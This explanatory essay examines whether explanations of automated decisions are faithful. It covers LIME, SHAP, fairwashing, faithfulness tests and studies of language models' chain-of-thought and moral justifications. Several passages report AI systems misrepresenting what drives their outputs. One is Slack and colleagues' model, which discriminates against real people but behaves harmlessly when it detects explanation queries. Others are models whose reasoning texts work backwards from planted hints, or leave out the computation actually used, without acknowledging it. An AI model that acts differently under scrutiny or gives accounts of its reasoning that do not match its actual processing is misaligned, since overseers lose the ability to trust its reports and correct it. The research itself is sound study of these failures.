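LIME's linear model has no way to represent a penalty that applies only when two facts occur together. It implies that the patient would score 69.5 if she neither lived alone nor had missed an appointment, but the true figure is 56. A wider neighbourhood makes things worse. If all eight copies count equally, the best fit is

76 − 14 × (over 80) − 12 × (lives alone) − 12 × (missed an appointment)

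Age is now the largest factor. The fitted model also implies that a younger patient in the same circumstances would score 52 and get a place. In fact, the younger patient would score 46 and be turned away. A patient who read this explanation as a prediction would therefore wrongly conclude that she was turned away because of her age.

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the black box is highly non-linear even close to the case, there may be no faithful linear explanation. They suggested measuring how well the explanation fits the black box's outputs on the altered copies and showing the user the result.

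Ten years later, the problem is smaller for SHAP than for LIME. In *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026) tested post hoc methods on a model that predicts from survey answers whether someone has had a heart attack. The model adds up readable curves, so the true importance of each feature can be calculated. They compared each method's ranking of the features with the true ranking using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. KernelSHAP, a version of SHAP that works on any model, rose from 0.724 with 25 samples to 0.870 with 500. LIME stayed near 0.63 regardless of the number of samples, and only about six of its top ten features were in the true top ten. These importances are for the whole population, so the test doesn't measure how often the explanation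 of a single decision is wrong.

SHAP explanations can also be unstable. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, kept the classifier fixed and grouped people's ages into bins. At most 5.8% of the predicted classes changed, but between 45% and 94% of cases had a large change in their SHAP values with no change of class. Some of these changes are legitimate, because binning can shift a score without changing the class. But someone who reads "age: −14" as a fact about her age would not expect it to depend on how an engineer had grouped the ages. On repeated runs, LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than SHAP.

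### Good explanations that disagree

SHAP ranks the patient's age first and the narrower version of LIME ranks it last, although both calculations are correct. SHAP's scores for the same decision can also change with the choice of reference patient. If the reference patient lived alone too, the missed appointment would get the full 24 points and living alone would get none.

In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) investigated how often explanations of the same prediction disagree. Of the 25 data scientists they interviewed, 21 had run into such disagreements. They then compared six explanation methods on several kinds of data. For a neural network that predicted reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for some defendants. Agreement was much better for images divided into patches, where LIME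 and KernelSHAP had a rank correlation of 0.90. Krishna and colleagues also asked practitioners how they dealt with disagreements. In 86% of the answers, practitioners either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know what to do.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes a partial remedy, which is to make agreement between explanation methods one of the goals of training the model. This could help a hospital avoid giving conflicting explanations of the same decision, but two methods can agree and both be wrong.

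The disagreements can harm people. In the United States, lenders must give rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with a version of SHAP. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, imagine an applicant with a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit. Together these add 4 to the risk score, though neither adds anything alone. Late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 each to the short history and the credit use, so if the letter has room for only two reasons, the lender lists the late payments and the inquiries. If the figure for credit use was a clerical error, correcting it would help the applicant more than fixing either of the listed problems, but nothing in the letter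 would lead the applicant to check it.

Ranking factors by the effect of changing each one alone would solve this case but fail in others. Suppose a penalty applies if either of two factors is bad, and both are. The penalty still applies if only one is changed, so this method would give both factors an effect of zero.

### Explanations chosen to look fair

So far everyone has been honest. Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed what a company could do if it wanted to hide discrimination. They define *fairwashing* as promoting the false perception that a model respects some ethical values. Their program, LaundryML, looks for short lists of if-then rules that imitate a black box but treat groups more equally. It searches for lists with low values of

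(1 − β) × misclassification + β × unfairness + λK

Misclassification is the share of cases in which the rules and the black box disagree. Unfairness is the gap between two groups' rates of favourable outcomes. K is the number of rules, and λ sets the penalty for longer lists. A higher β puts more weight on looking fair. The program produces many rule lists, and the company can pick the one that suits it.

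A black-box model used census data to predict whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people demanding an explanation, its rates of favourable predictions for men and women differed by 0.13. Aïvodji and colleagues found a rule list that matched 90.8% of the model's predictions but had a gap of only 0.058. On data about reoffending, the racial gap was 0.17 for the black box and 0.080 for their rule list, but the rules matched only 74.8% of the predictions, and a careful auditor might well notice the mismatch.

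Explaining one decision at a time made the deception easier, because a set of rules had to match the black box on only one person. There were 2,634 women with unfavourable predictions whose neighbourhoods in the data showed a clear gap between the sexes. For every one of them, the program found rules that gave the same answer as the black box but showed no gap in her neighbourhood.

A company can also hide bias by tampering with the model. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial inputs that often don't resemble real people. In 2020, Slack and colleagues exploited this with a model that discriminated against real people but behaved harmlessly when it detected such inputs, so the explanations made it look fair. In *SHLIME* (2025), Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues reproduced the attack and found that some combinations of LIME and SHAP were substantially better at exposing the bias.

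Fairwashing is possible using only true statements. The hospital has two equally close counterfactuals, and it could always send the one about the missed appointment, which makes the refusal sound like the patient's fault. Neither counterfactual mentions her age, although age lowered her score by 14 points and would by itself exclude an 85-year-old with 60 points for need and no missed appointments. Wachter and colleagues warned that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is no evidence that race was irrelevant. In their law-school example, the counterfactuals for Black students changed their race and those for white students did not, although the same network had scored both groups.

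*On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reviews defences against fairwashing. For example, an auditor can check whether a stand-in model imitates the black box equally well for different groups, though an honest but imperfect stand-in will also show some difference. The paper concludes that fairwashing cannot be completely eliminated in general. According to the survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), fairwashing remains possible even when the model's predictions are public, as long as the auditor relies on post hoc explanations without inspecting the model itself.

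### Rudin's argument

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, concludes that people should stop using black boxes for high-stakes decisions. A second model that explains a black box "must be wrong" somewhere, because if it matched the black box everywhere, nobody would need the black box. If the second model is right 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the reader doesn't know which.

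Rudin also points out that two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Programs that predict reoffending usually rely on age and criminal history, which are correlated with race. An explanation model could therefore predict such a program's outputs quite well from race, even if the program never used race. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake when it accused COMPAS, a proprietary program used in American courts, of depending on race. LaundryML does the reverse, using rules that barely use a sensitive feature to imitate a model that does use it.

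Rudin's alternative is a model that people can read from the start. Rudin calls it a myth that such models are less accurate when the data has meaningful features. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors and is no more accurate than three rules about age and past crimes. The heart-attack study also supports Rudin's view. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, its readable model scored 0.8430 and the best of the nine others scored 0.8440. This is good evidence for survey data, but it doesn't settle whether readable models are as accurate for images or free text.

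A readable model can still be unfair, like the organ queue that penalised red sports cars. The readable heart-attack model initially caught 89.0% of men's heart attacks but only 75.4% of women's, a gap about as large as a black-box competitor's. Bin Tareaf and colleagues nearly closed the gap by editing the model's curves. Adjusting the threshold for each sex worked about as well, but the edit had the advantage that anyone could inspect it.

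Rudin's claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong, because it applies only to explanations that stand in for the whole model. A counterfactual such as "If you had missed no appointments, you would have got a place" attempts less. It is exactly true of the hospital's model, and anyone with access can confirm it by running the model once more. The argument-based reconstruction of the eldercare robot goes further and matches the robot's choice in every situation its proof covers. Rudin could answer that the robot's principle was readable to begin with, but a counterfactual can be true even when the model is unreadable. Its weakness is that it is incomplete.

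### What a faithfulness test measures

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually determined the decision. Researchers usually test it by changing the input again and checking whether the output responds as the explanation implies. One such test, *explanation infidelity*, calculates

E[ (φ · I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])² ]

where I is a change to the input, φ is the list of attributions and s is the model's score. It is the average squared error when someone uses the attributions to predict the effect of a change, so lower is better. The table applies it to the patient with two different sets of changes. The last row gives each fact the full effect of changing it alone.

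| Attributions (age, alone, missed) | Error, changing one fact at a time | Error, changing all three at once |
|---|---|---|
| LIME: 14, 18, 18 | 24 | 144 |
| SHAP: 14, 12, 12 | 96 | 0 |
| Single changes: 14, 24, 24 | 0 | 576 |

So a post hoc explanation can pass a test with a perfect score, but which explanation passes depends on the test. Changing one fact at a time suits a patient who wants to know what would have made a difference. Changing all the facts at once is a weak test of SHAP, because SHAP values add up to the total by design. An explanation that attributed all 38 points to age would also pass. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the general point that methods whose values add up to the total pass such a test trivially.

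Tests also conflict when the hospital can name only one reason. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the score moves when the named fact is removed. Removing the missed appointment moves it by 24 and removing age moves it by 14, so the missed appointment is the better explanation by this test. *Sufficiency* measures how close the score stays to the original, 32, when only the named fact is kept. Age alone gives 56 and the missed appointment alone gives 70, so age is the better explanation by this second test.

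Shanklin and colleagues prove that infidelity, comprehensiveness and sufficiency can each reverse the others' rankings. They argue that this is to be expected, because calling an explanation "faithful" doesn't specify what it claims. A list of features might mean that the decision depended on them or that they were enough to produce it. Someone has to choose the claim before testing it, and how the explanation will be used can guide the choice. For instance, a refused applicant needs a comparison with someone who only just qualified, not with an ideal candidate.

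Changing a model's inputs to test an explanation can distort the result. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that rankings of explanation methods depend heavily on what replaces the removed features. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) therefore defines faithfulness relative to a stated set of changes and a stated tolerance for error, and requires that training has prepared the model for inputs changed in those ways. Without that training, a bad result may only show that the model behaves oddly on unfamiliar inputs.

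An explanation method that passes one test may still fail another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) describes interventions on 116 internal features of a language model. SHAP's ranking of the features' importance correlated modestly with the size of their real effects, at about 0.26 to 0.28. SHAP gave almost no indication of whether a feature raised or lowered the output.

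Most tests don't examine the model's internal workings. The eight that Shanklin and colleagues analysed use only the model's scores for the original input and for altered versions of it. If the hospital replaced its formula with a table listing the score for every possible patient, each of these tests would give the same result as before.

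## Do language models defend moral verdicts with the reasoning that produced them?

A language model will give its reasons if asked, so getting an explanation doesn't require LIME, SHAP or a search for counterfactuals. Many models also write out their reasoning before giving a moral verdict. The verdict then comes with two texts: the *reasoning text*, or chain of thought, which precedes it, and a justification, which follows it and is written for the reader.

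Suppose a carer asks a model whether to tell a patient's daughter that her father has refused his medicine. In its reasoning text, the model writes that the patient values his privacy and that the carer could respect this by talking to him first. It then answers "Not yet" and gives a different reason, that the patient may hide his next refusal if the carer calls the daughter. Both reasons are sensible, but something else could have caused the verdict, such as the way the carer worded the question.

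### Why neither text has to report the computation

A language model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, calculating each one from all the text so far. Reasoning written before a verdict can therefore influence it, but a justification written afterwards cannot. Both are outputs of the model's calculations, and neither is guaranteed to describe those calculations.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) recounts how researchers traced the way the model Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. The model partly relied on something like a lookup table, with an entry for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, its explanation described adding the digits and carrying the one, which is a correct method, but left out the lookup.

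Reasoning written before an answer can mislead too. In another case, the researchers gave a model a trigonometry problem and a hint that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but its internal activity showed that it had worked backwards from the hint and picked an intermediate value of 0.8 because that would lead to 4.

According to Barez and colleagues, such mismatches are hard to avoid because a model computes along many routes at once, while a written explanation usually describes only one. The routes can also be redundant. When researchers deleted the step "144 = 12 × 12" from a model's reasoning about the square root of 144, it still answered 12.

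Barez and colleagues ask four things of a faithful text: its steps should make a difference, the conclusion should depend on them, no critical cause should be missing, and the reasoning should follow appropriate standards. The text need not describe every internal step. The fourth condition is questionable as a test of faithfulness, since a model that reasons badly could report its bad reasoning accurately, and they concede that it is not a strict requirement.

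### How often reasoning texts leave out a known cause

Researchers usually can't observe the true cause of an answer, so they supply one. *CRoS* (2026) describes a careful version of this method, the *hint test*. The experimenters choose open-ended questions that the model answers correctly, then ask them again with a hint that suggests a wrong answer. If the model switches to the suggested answer, the hint very probably caused the switch. Suppose a model switches on 40 of 100 questions, and its reasoning acknowledges the hint's influence in 10 of those 40 cases. The model's score is then 10/40, or 25%.

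In a 2025 study that Barez and colleagues cite, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Another study put DeepSeek-R1 at 59% and DeepSeek-V3, which was not specially trained to reason, at 7%. The two figures for DeepSeek-R1 show how much the score depends on the set-up. These models are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current ones.

*Lie to Me* (2026) found that models from every family acknowledged hints that applied social pressure less often than hints that involved breaking a rule. This is a problem for moral advice, because people who ask for it often make clear what they want to hear.

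Hint tests also show that the reasoning text and the final answer can differ. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) examined 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced an open-weight model, which is a model that anyone can download and run:

| Where the model mentioned the hint | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Reasoning text only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
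| Final answer only | 0.5% |

A reader who saw only the final answers would have missed the hint in about two-thirds of the cases. However, the study counted keywords, and a model can mention a hint without acknowledging that the hint affected its answer, so the 88% mention rate in the reasoning texts is not comparable with the 25% and 39% above.

A low score on a hint test shows that the text omitted something important, but some of the rest may still be relevant. Barez and colleagues cite a warning that these tests can overstate unfaithfulness. A text with a high score may still be incomplete, because the test covers only the one cause that the experimenters planted.

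Other researchers have measured when a model's answer becomes fixed. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) estimated the probability of the final answer after each step of reasoning. This probability often jumped in a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and then stayed the same. Stopping the models at that point shortened their reasoning by up to 55% and barely affected their performance. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) restarted a model's reasoning from each step to see how often it reached the same answer. Few steps made much difference, and two self-checking remarks that looked equally important could have very different effects.

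Some models settle on an answer before they begin to reason. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls this a "pre-committed answer". The reasoning that follows can still be true, since the considerations the model writes down may be the same ones that led it to the answer.

Barez and colleagues note that reasoning texts can matter more on hard questions, where the model needs the intermediate steps to get the answer. This may not apply to moral dilemmas, because a model can choose a side without working anything out, even though dilemmas are hard to resolve well.

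### Lofty reasons and ordinary choices

One way to study moral explanations is to check whether they fit the choices they accompany. In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models six classic dilemmas, including whether a man may steal a drug to save his wife. A judge model sorted more than 600 answers into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of the answers in the top two stages, compared with about 20% among people.

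Reasons and choices were strongly associated overall, but some models repeatedly gave high-stage reasons for choices that Kasat and colleagues considered typical of lower stages. This gap was largest for GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B and smallest for two large models trained to reason.

A mismatch between the stage of a model's reasons and the stage of its chosen action is weak evidence of insincere reasoning, because the mismatch may come from the scoring. In Kohlberg's theory, a stage describes someone's reasons, and people at the same stage can disagree about whether a man should steal a drug to save his wife. Even a perfect match wouldn't show that the reasons caused the choice, because a model could choose first and then find reasons that fit.

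### Nine models under questioning

In the most direct comparison of the two texts, Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert asked how well a model could defend each one when someone questioned it.

They used the critical questions that belong to argumentation schemes from the philosopher Douglas Walton and colleagues. A scheme of this kind is also behind the automated library's arguments. The carer's case contains two schemes. The reasoning text used *value-based practical reasoning*, which recommends an action because it serves a goal that one's values support. Someone could ask whether another action would serve the goal better, or whether a different value conflicts with it. The justification used an *argument from consequences*. Someone could ask how likely the patient is to hide a refusal, what the evidence for this is, and whether calling the daughter would also do some good.

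Henselmans and colleagues took 200 dilemmas from the ambiguous part of a collection called MoralChoice and removed the two ready-made options, so that models could give any verdict they liked. Each of nine models then went through four phases:

1. The model wrote its reasoning, a verdict and a justification. Seven models had a built-in reasoning channel. The other two, Mistral Large 2512 and Llama 3.3, had instructions to think aloud before answering.
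2. Claude Sonnet 4.6 identified the main scheme in each text. It chose from 13 schemes that suit moral questions or, if none fitted, from about 45 others. It then reworded the scheme's critical questions to fit the dilemma.
3. The model answered the questions about its reasoning and, separately, those about its justification.
4. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 independently scored the answers.

The judges scored every answer, and then the defence as a whole, on three criteria from the philosopher Trudy Govier: whether the premises are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion. They gave each criterion 0 if it was unmet, 0.5 if partly met and 1 if fully met.

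Two judges were to score two texts from each of nine models on each of 200 dilemmas, for a total of 7,200 sets of scores. Of these, 400 are missing because GPT-5.4's reasoning was encrypted, and another 22 because of refusals and technical failures. The remaining 6,778 cover 3,389 defences, each scored twice. The judges agreed in 89.6% of cases on whether a defence had failed any criterion, and a human reviewer decided the rest.

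| Model | Average score | Lead of reasoning, by question | Lead of reasoning, whole defence | Same scheme in both texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.79 | 0.008 | 0.034 | 62.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.79 | 0.017 | 0.012 | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.75 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 79.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.80 | 0.015 | 0.008 | 78.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.89 | – | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.83 | 0.025 | 0.018 | 77.0% |
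| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.80 | 0.032 | 0.032 | 79.0% |
| Mistral Large 2512 | 0.74 | 0.024 | 0.026 | 66.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 0.71 | 0.015 | 0.041 | 58.0% |

All eight models with readable reasoning defended that reasoning slightly better than they defended their justifications. A step on the scale is worth 0.5, so a lead of 0.03 means that about one rating in seventeen was a step higher. For DeepSeek and GLM, the lead on the whole defence was small enough to be due to chance. The paper's abstract reports an advantage on every criterion, but its detailed results show no significant difference in the relevance of individual answers, where nearly every model scored close to the maximum.

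Most failures were for insufficient grounds, and failures were concentrated in two models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 failed at least one criterion in 54.8% of its scored defences and Llama 3.3 in 50.6%, while GPT-5.4 failed in 1.0%. Weak defences were about as long as strong ones but contained more words such as "might" and "could". Models contradicted themselves outright or abandoned their original argument in only 2.1% of the scored defences. More often, a model qualified its claim after a question exposed a difficulty. That may be the right response to an ambiguous dilemma, and Henselmans and colleagues acknowledge that their scoring can't distinguish a justified qualification from an evasive one.

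### What the change of scheme means

The reasoning text and the justification used the same argument scheme in 58% to 79.5% of cases, depending on the model. Value-based practical reasoning fell from about 72% of the reasoning texts to 67% of the justifications, while arguments from consequences rose from about 8% to 16%. Henselmans and colleagues suggest that consequences are easier to defend in a short text for readers. Someone who read only the justifications would overestimate the role of consequences in the reasoning texts.

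Agreement averaged 72% across the eight models. Because one scheme dominates, two labels drawn at random from these overall shares would match about half the time, so 72% is well above chance but still far from a consistent line of argument. Some of the disagreement may be noise, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 assigned all the labels and might label the same argument differently on two occasions. Having it label every text twice would show how often this happens. Llama's 58% is particularly doubtful, because Llama often ignored the required answer format and the software then treated its whole first response as reasoning.

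A model's reasoning and its justification can also share a scheme but give different reasons. The reasoning could cite the patient's privacy and the justification his safety, and both would count as value-based practical reasoning.

### Other explanations for the lead

The comparison between reasoning and justification wasn't quite fair. Models usually can't access their earlier reasoning, so the researchers pasted it back in before asking about it. A model therefore had both texts when defending its reasoning, but only the justification when defending its justification. Henselmans and colleagues say they can't rule out this difference as the cause of the lead. Giving the model a second copy of the justification, introduced in the same way, would help test this.

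Length is a less likely cause. For most models, the reasoning was 1.5 to 5 times as long as the justification, but GLM 5.1 had the largest ratio and the smallest lead on the whole defence. Claude's reasoning text also had a lead, even though it was shorter than its justification.

That shorter text, however, was a summary of Claude's reasoning. Anthropic and Google supply only summaries of what their models write, and these can misrepresent the original, so for Claude and Gemini the study compares justifications with summaries. It makes no comparison for GPT-5.4, although that model's justifications were the best defended.

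Both judges were also subjects, so they could have favoured their own defences. But Claude judged its own defences harshly, and GPT-5.4 found that Claude's defences gave insufficient support at essentially the same rate. The two judges also almost always agreed that GPT-5.4's defences passed. The overlap between judges and subjects matters more for the schemes, which had no second judge.

Even with these problems, the study could show that models can usually give relevant answers to questions about their arguments. Henselmans and colleagues take this as evidence against the strong form of the facsimile problem, in which a process that only imitates moral reasoning fails when questioned. That conclusion depends on how good an imitation can be, since a model trained on many moral debates may imitate both the opening arguments and the replies.

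The study also cannot show what caused a verdict, because nobody changed the reasoning to see whether the verdict would change. A model might defend its written reasoning very well even if that reasoning had no effect on its verdict.

### Training a model to argue well

If good arguments lead to good judgments, rewarding a model for its arguments should improve its verdicts. De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet tested this at Google DeepMind on a small model, Gemma-4 4B, in *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026).

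The 156 dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels. A logic program checked that each of the two duties in a dilemma could be fulfilled alone but not together, so that the model couldn't answer with a compromise. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from each of five ethical standpoints, such as utilitarianism and care ethics. It then judged its own answers by comparing every pair within a set of eight in both orders, which took 56 comparisons per set. Winning answers received a higher reward.

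The model learned to sound more certain. It used "must" and "should" more often and "because" less often, whichever ethical standpoint it had to take. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues then tested it on other moral questions:

| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
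| Accepted the user's framing of a problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picked the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model gave steadier verdicts, but it was no better at questioning a user's account of a quarrel and was slightly worse at fables. The order of the options affected its verdicts less, which is an improvement because order is morally irrelevant, but consistent verdicts can still be wrong.

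The experiment changed the training and compared the same model before and after, so it is reasonable evidence that the training caused these changes. Two variants, one trained on synthetic dilemmas, also became steadier without becoming less sycophantic. But the researchers ran each version only once, on one small model, and always with the model as its own judge. Larger models or a separate judge might give different results.

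It says less about what caused any particular verdict, but one finding concerns the relationship between a model's reasoning and its visible answer. The main version applied the reward only to the answer. The reasoning shrank from 392 to 265 words, the answers grew from 780 to 1,078, and the overlap in vocabulary between them fell by 35%. When the reward applied to both texts, the overlap rose by 4%. Shared vocabulary is a crude measure, since a paraphrase can give the same reasons in different words, but the result suggests that training a model to write persuasive answers can make them diverge from the reasoning that precedes them.

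### Looking inside a small model

Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity instead of its words. In *Frame-Conditioned Moral Computation in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct*, Dasdan, Shah and colleagues (2026) recorded which *neurons*, the small computing units of the network, were unusually active on 54 moral prompts. Their tool, Transluce, includes an automatically written description of what each neuron responds to. They counted a neuron as ethics-related if its description contained words such as "moral", "harm" or "fairness", after removing false matches.

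About 5% of the listed neurons were ethics-related in each of the four groups of prompts, but their ranking varied more. When the researchers sorted the neurons by how active they were, the first ethics-related one had a median position of 3 for the two groups of variants of the trolley problem, in which someone can divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The median was 9 for the other two groups. In a prompt that asked the model to rank moral values such as care and loyalty, the first ethics-related neuron came 78th, even though the prompt was full of moral words. The trolley result depends heavily on a single neuron, whose description mentions ethical dilemmas and utilitarianism. If that neuron isn't counted as ethics-related, the medians for the two groups of trolley variants become 6 and 7.

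Many of the most active neurons and the largest groups of related neurons had descriptions that matched the setting, such as railways or medicine. Dasdan and colleagues argue that this doesn't show the model processed the setting instead of the ethics, because medical knowledge can be part of good moral reasoning about a medical case, and a neuron can carry morally relevant information without a moral word in its description. They also had no comparable non-moral prompts, so there is no baseline for judging whether 5% is high or low.

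In 31 trolley variants, the model recommended diverting the trolley 19 times, recommended against it once and gave no clear recommendation 11 times. The one time it recommended against diverting, five wealthy people would have died to spare a homeless person. When five homeless people were in danger and a wealthy person was on the other track, it recommended diverting. This looks like a preference based on wealth, but it could also be chance, because the researchers kept only one response to each prompt.

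The audit can't show which neurons produced a verdict, because the verdicts and the neuron readings came from separate runs of each prompt and the researchers did not switch any neurons off. It can identify candidate neurons for an experiment, but Dasdan and colleagues state that it did not measure causal contribution.

Other studies did intervene, and found that steering a model's internal activity along moral directions changed its outputs. This is much better evidence about causes than studies without interventions can provide. However, strongly amplifying a feature shows only that it can change a verdict. To find out whether the feature mattered to a particular verdict, a researcher has to remove it in that case and check whether the verdict changes. Even then, the model may reach the same verdict by another route, which would hide the feature's effect.

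### Letting a formula decide

A designer can avoid some of these problems by having the language model write arguments and give each a weight, then using a fixed formula to turn them into a decision. The weighted arguments determine the result, whatever else the model may have computed.

*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) presents a system of this kind called ArgEval and applies it to treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads clinical guidelines and lists the possible treatments. It writes arguments for and against each treatment, giving each argument a weight and the conditions under which it applies. The model then extracts facts such as age from a patient's case description. A program deletes every argument whose conditions the patient doesn't meet, along with any arguments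 that depend on it, and the formula scores what is left.

The result is a *weighted argument graph*. Unlike Dung's frameworks, it contains support as well as attack, and arguments have strengths between 0 and 1 instead of being accepted or not. Each argument starts with a base score v₀. The formula first combines the strengths v₁, …, vₙ of its attackers:

F(v₁, …, vₙ) = 1 − (1 − v₁)(1 − v₂)…(1 − vₙ)

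It combines the supporters in the same way, and F is 0 if there are none. Write a for the combined attack and s for the combined support. The argument's final strength is

- v₀ − v₀(a − s) if the attack is stronger,
- v₀ + (1 − v₀)(s − a) if the support is stronger,
- v₀ if they are equal.

The refused medicine makes a small example, with invented weights:

| Argument | Role | Base score |
|---|---|---|
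| Notify the overseer | the proposal | 0.5 |
| Missing the medicine could harm the patient | supports notifying | 0.6 |
| The patient is entitled to refuse | attacks notifying | 0.8 |
| The patient is confused this morning | attacks the entitlement | 0.5 |

The calculation starts from the arguments that nothing attacks or supports:

1. Harm and confusion keep their base scores, 0.6 and 0.5.
2. Entitlement faces an attack of 0.5 and has no support, so its strength is 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4.
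3. The proposal has support of 0.6 and faces an attack of 0.4, so its strength is 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.6 − 0.4) = 0.6.

If the system recommends anything above 0.5, it recommends notifying the overseer. Anyone with the graph can repeat these steps and get 0.6.

If the model had given the patient's confusion a weight of 0.2, entitlement would keep a strength of 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.64, and the proposal would fall to 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.64 − 0.6) = 0.48. The system would then no longer recommend notifying. The decision changes when the weight passes 0.25.

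The wording of the arguments can matter just as much, because the formula treats a paraphrase as a new argument. If the weight stays at 0.2 but the model writes the point about harm twice, as "Missing the medicine could harm the patient" and "The patient's health depends on this medicine", each with a score of 0.6, their combined support is 1 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.84. The proposal's score rises to 0.5 + 0.5 × (0.84 − 0.64) = 0.6, and the system once again recommends notifying.

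### How much the written arguments matter in practice

Dejl and colleagues tested 16 versions of ArgEval on 360 invented patients and nine treatments. The versions differed in which language model they used, how many layers of arguments it wrote, whether it also gave the treatment itself a base score, and whether it used an argumentation scheme. The researchers developed the scheme with a medical expert and included critical questions, such as whether the patient had any contraindications.

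The share of scores that matched the expert-approved labels ranged from 0.44 to 0.88. Asking the two language models directly for a score gave match rates of 0.88 and 0.86, so the best versions of ArgEval did about as well as the models alone. The scheme had no consistent effect. With one model, it raised the match rate from 0.69 to 0.80 for graphs with one layer of arguments but lowered it from 0.85 to 0.70 for graphs with two layers.

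The criteria behind these match rates are lenient. A score from 0.5 to 1 counts as correct for a recommended treatment, 0.25 to 0.75 for a possible one and 0 to 0.5 for an unsuitable one, so a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would apparently match every label. In half the versions, a treatment starts at 0.5 and stays there if no arguments apply to the patient, so some of these versions' matches may mean little. Dejl and colleagues also compared how the systems ranked the treatments, which is a better test of whether the scores are useful. The best versions did well on that too.

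The spread from 0.44 to 0.88 shows that the way the graph is built matters a great deal, even with the same formula. It doesn't show how much two runs of the same version would differ. They would probably differ somewhat, because the models ran at a temperature of 1.0, which makes their choice of each token partly random. Building the graph several times with the same settings and comparing the decisions would measure this variation.

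ArgEval partly reduces the problem by writing its arguments before it is given any patient's details and reusing them across patients. Earlier systems had the model write new arguments for each patient, so it could reach a conclusion about the patient first and then choose arguments and weights to support it. Because ArgEval's arguments are shared, a correction to one also applies to later patients, which matters for people who want to challenge a decision.

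The model still has to read each case and can misread it. For one patient, ArgEval had the right arguments against surgery but failed to apply them to a tumour in the thalamus, deep inside the brain, so the formula scored surgery too highly. Rerunning only the formula would have produced the same wrong score.

Dejl and colleagues call these graphs inherently faithful explanations. A graph does faithfully explain how the score was computed, but not how the model read the case, chose the arguments and weighed them. To make a decision reproducible, the system has to store the finished graph and the facts it extracted, because the model may write a different graph if it starts again. This record still doesn't explain the weights. If the patient's daughter asks why his confusion counted for 0.5 and not 0.2, any reason the model writes for her would be another post hoc explanation.

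## Can an after-the-fact justification do the job of a record?

A reason that a model writes afterwards can still be a good one. If the patient didn't recognise his nurse this morning, that is a reason to doubt his refusal, whether or not it affected the weight of 0.5. Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu, in *Three Observations about Justifying AI*, describe medical software in which a black box would make a recommendation and a second algorithm would write a medical justification for it. Programs of this kind already exist for pictures. When the first algorithm identifies a bird as a western grebe, the second justifies that answer.

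Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in a journal article and its published *Correction*, argue that if the justifications are good, nobody needs to know how the black box works. They have in mind decisions that a person makes on an algorithm's recommendation. Their argument has four premises:

1. People need to know whether a decision is correct and to understand why.
2. Facts about the options and the people concerned make a decision correct. How an algorithm reached its recommendation doesn't settle whether those facts obtain.
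3. A second system can point out those facts even if the first system relied on something else.
4. Such reasons serve fairness, planning, trust and the ability to challenge decisions at least as well as transparency does. Transparency here means that people can examine how the algorithm works.

They conclude that sound justifications make transparency unnecessary.

Their main example is Dave, who has late-stage cancer and a few months to live. Chemotherapy and radiotherapy might give him a few more years, but would probably also cause mouth ulcers and loss of appetite. His doctor, Susan, leans toward chemotherapy because most patients would accept these side effects. But Dave comes from a culture in which food is central, and he sees little point in living if he can't enjoy eating. Palliative care would suit him better, although neither of them has realised this. The software recommends palliative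 care, partly because of Dave's ethnicity.

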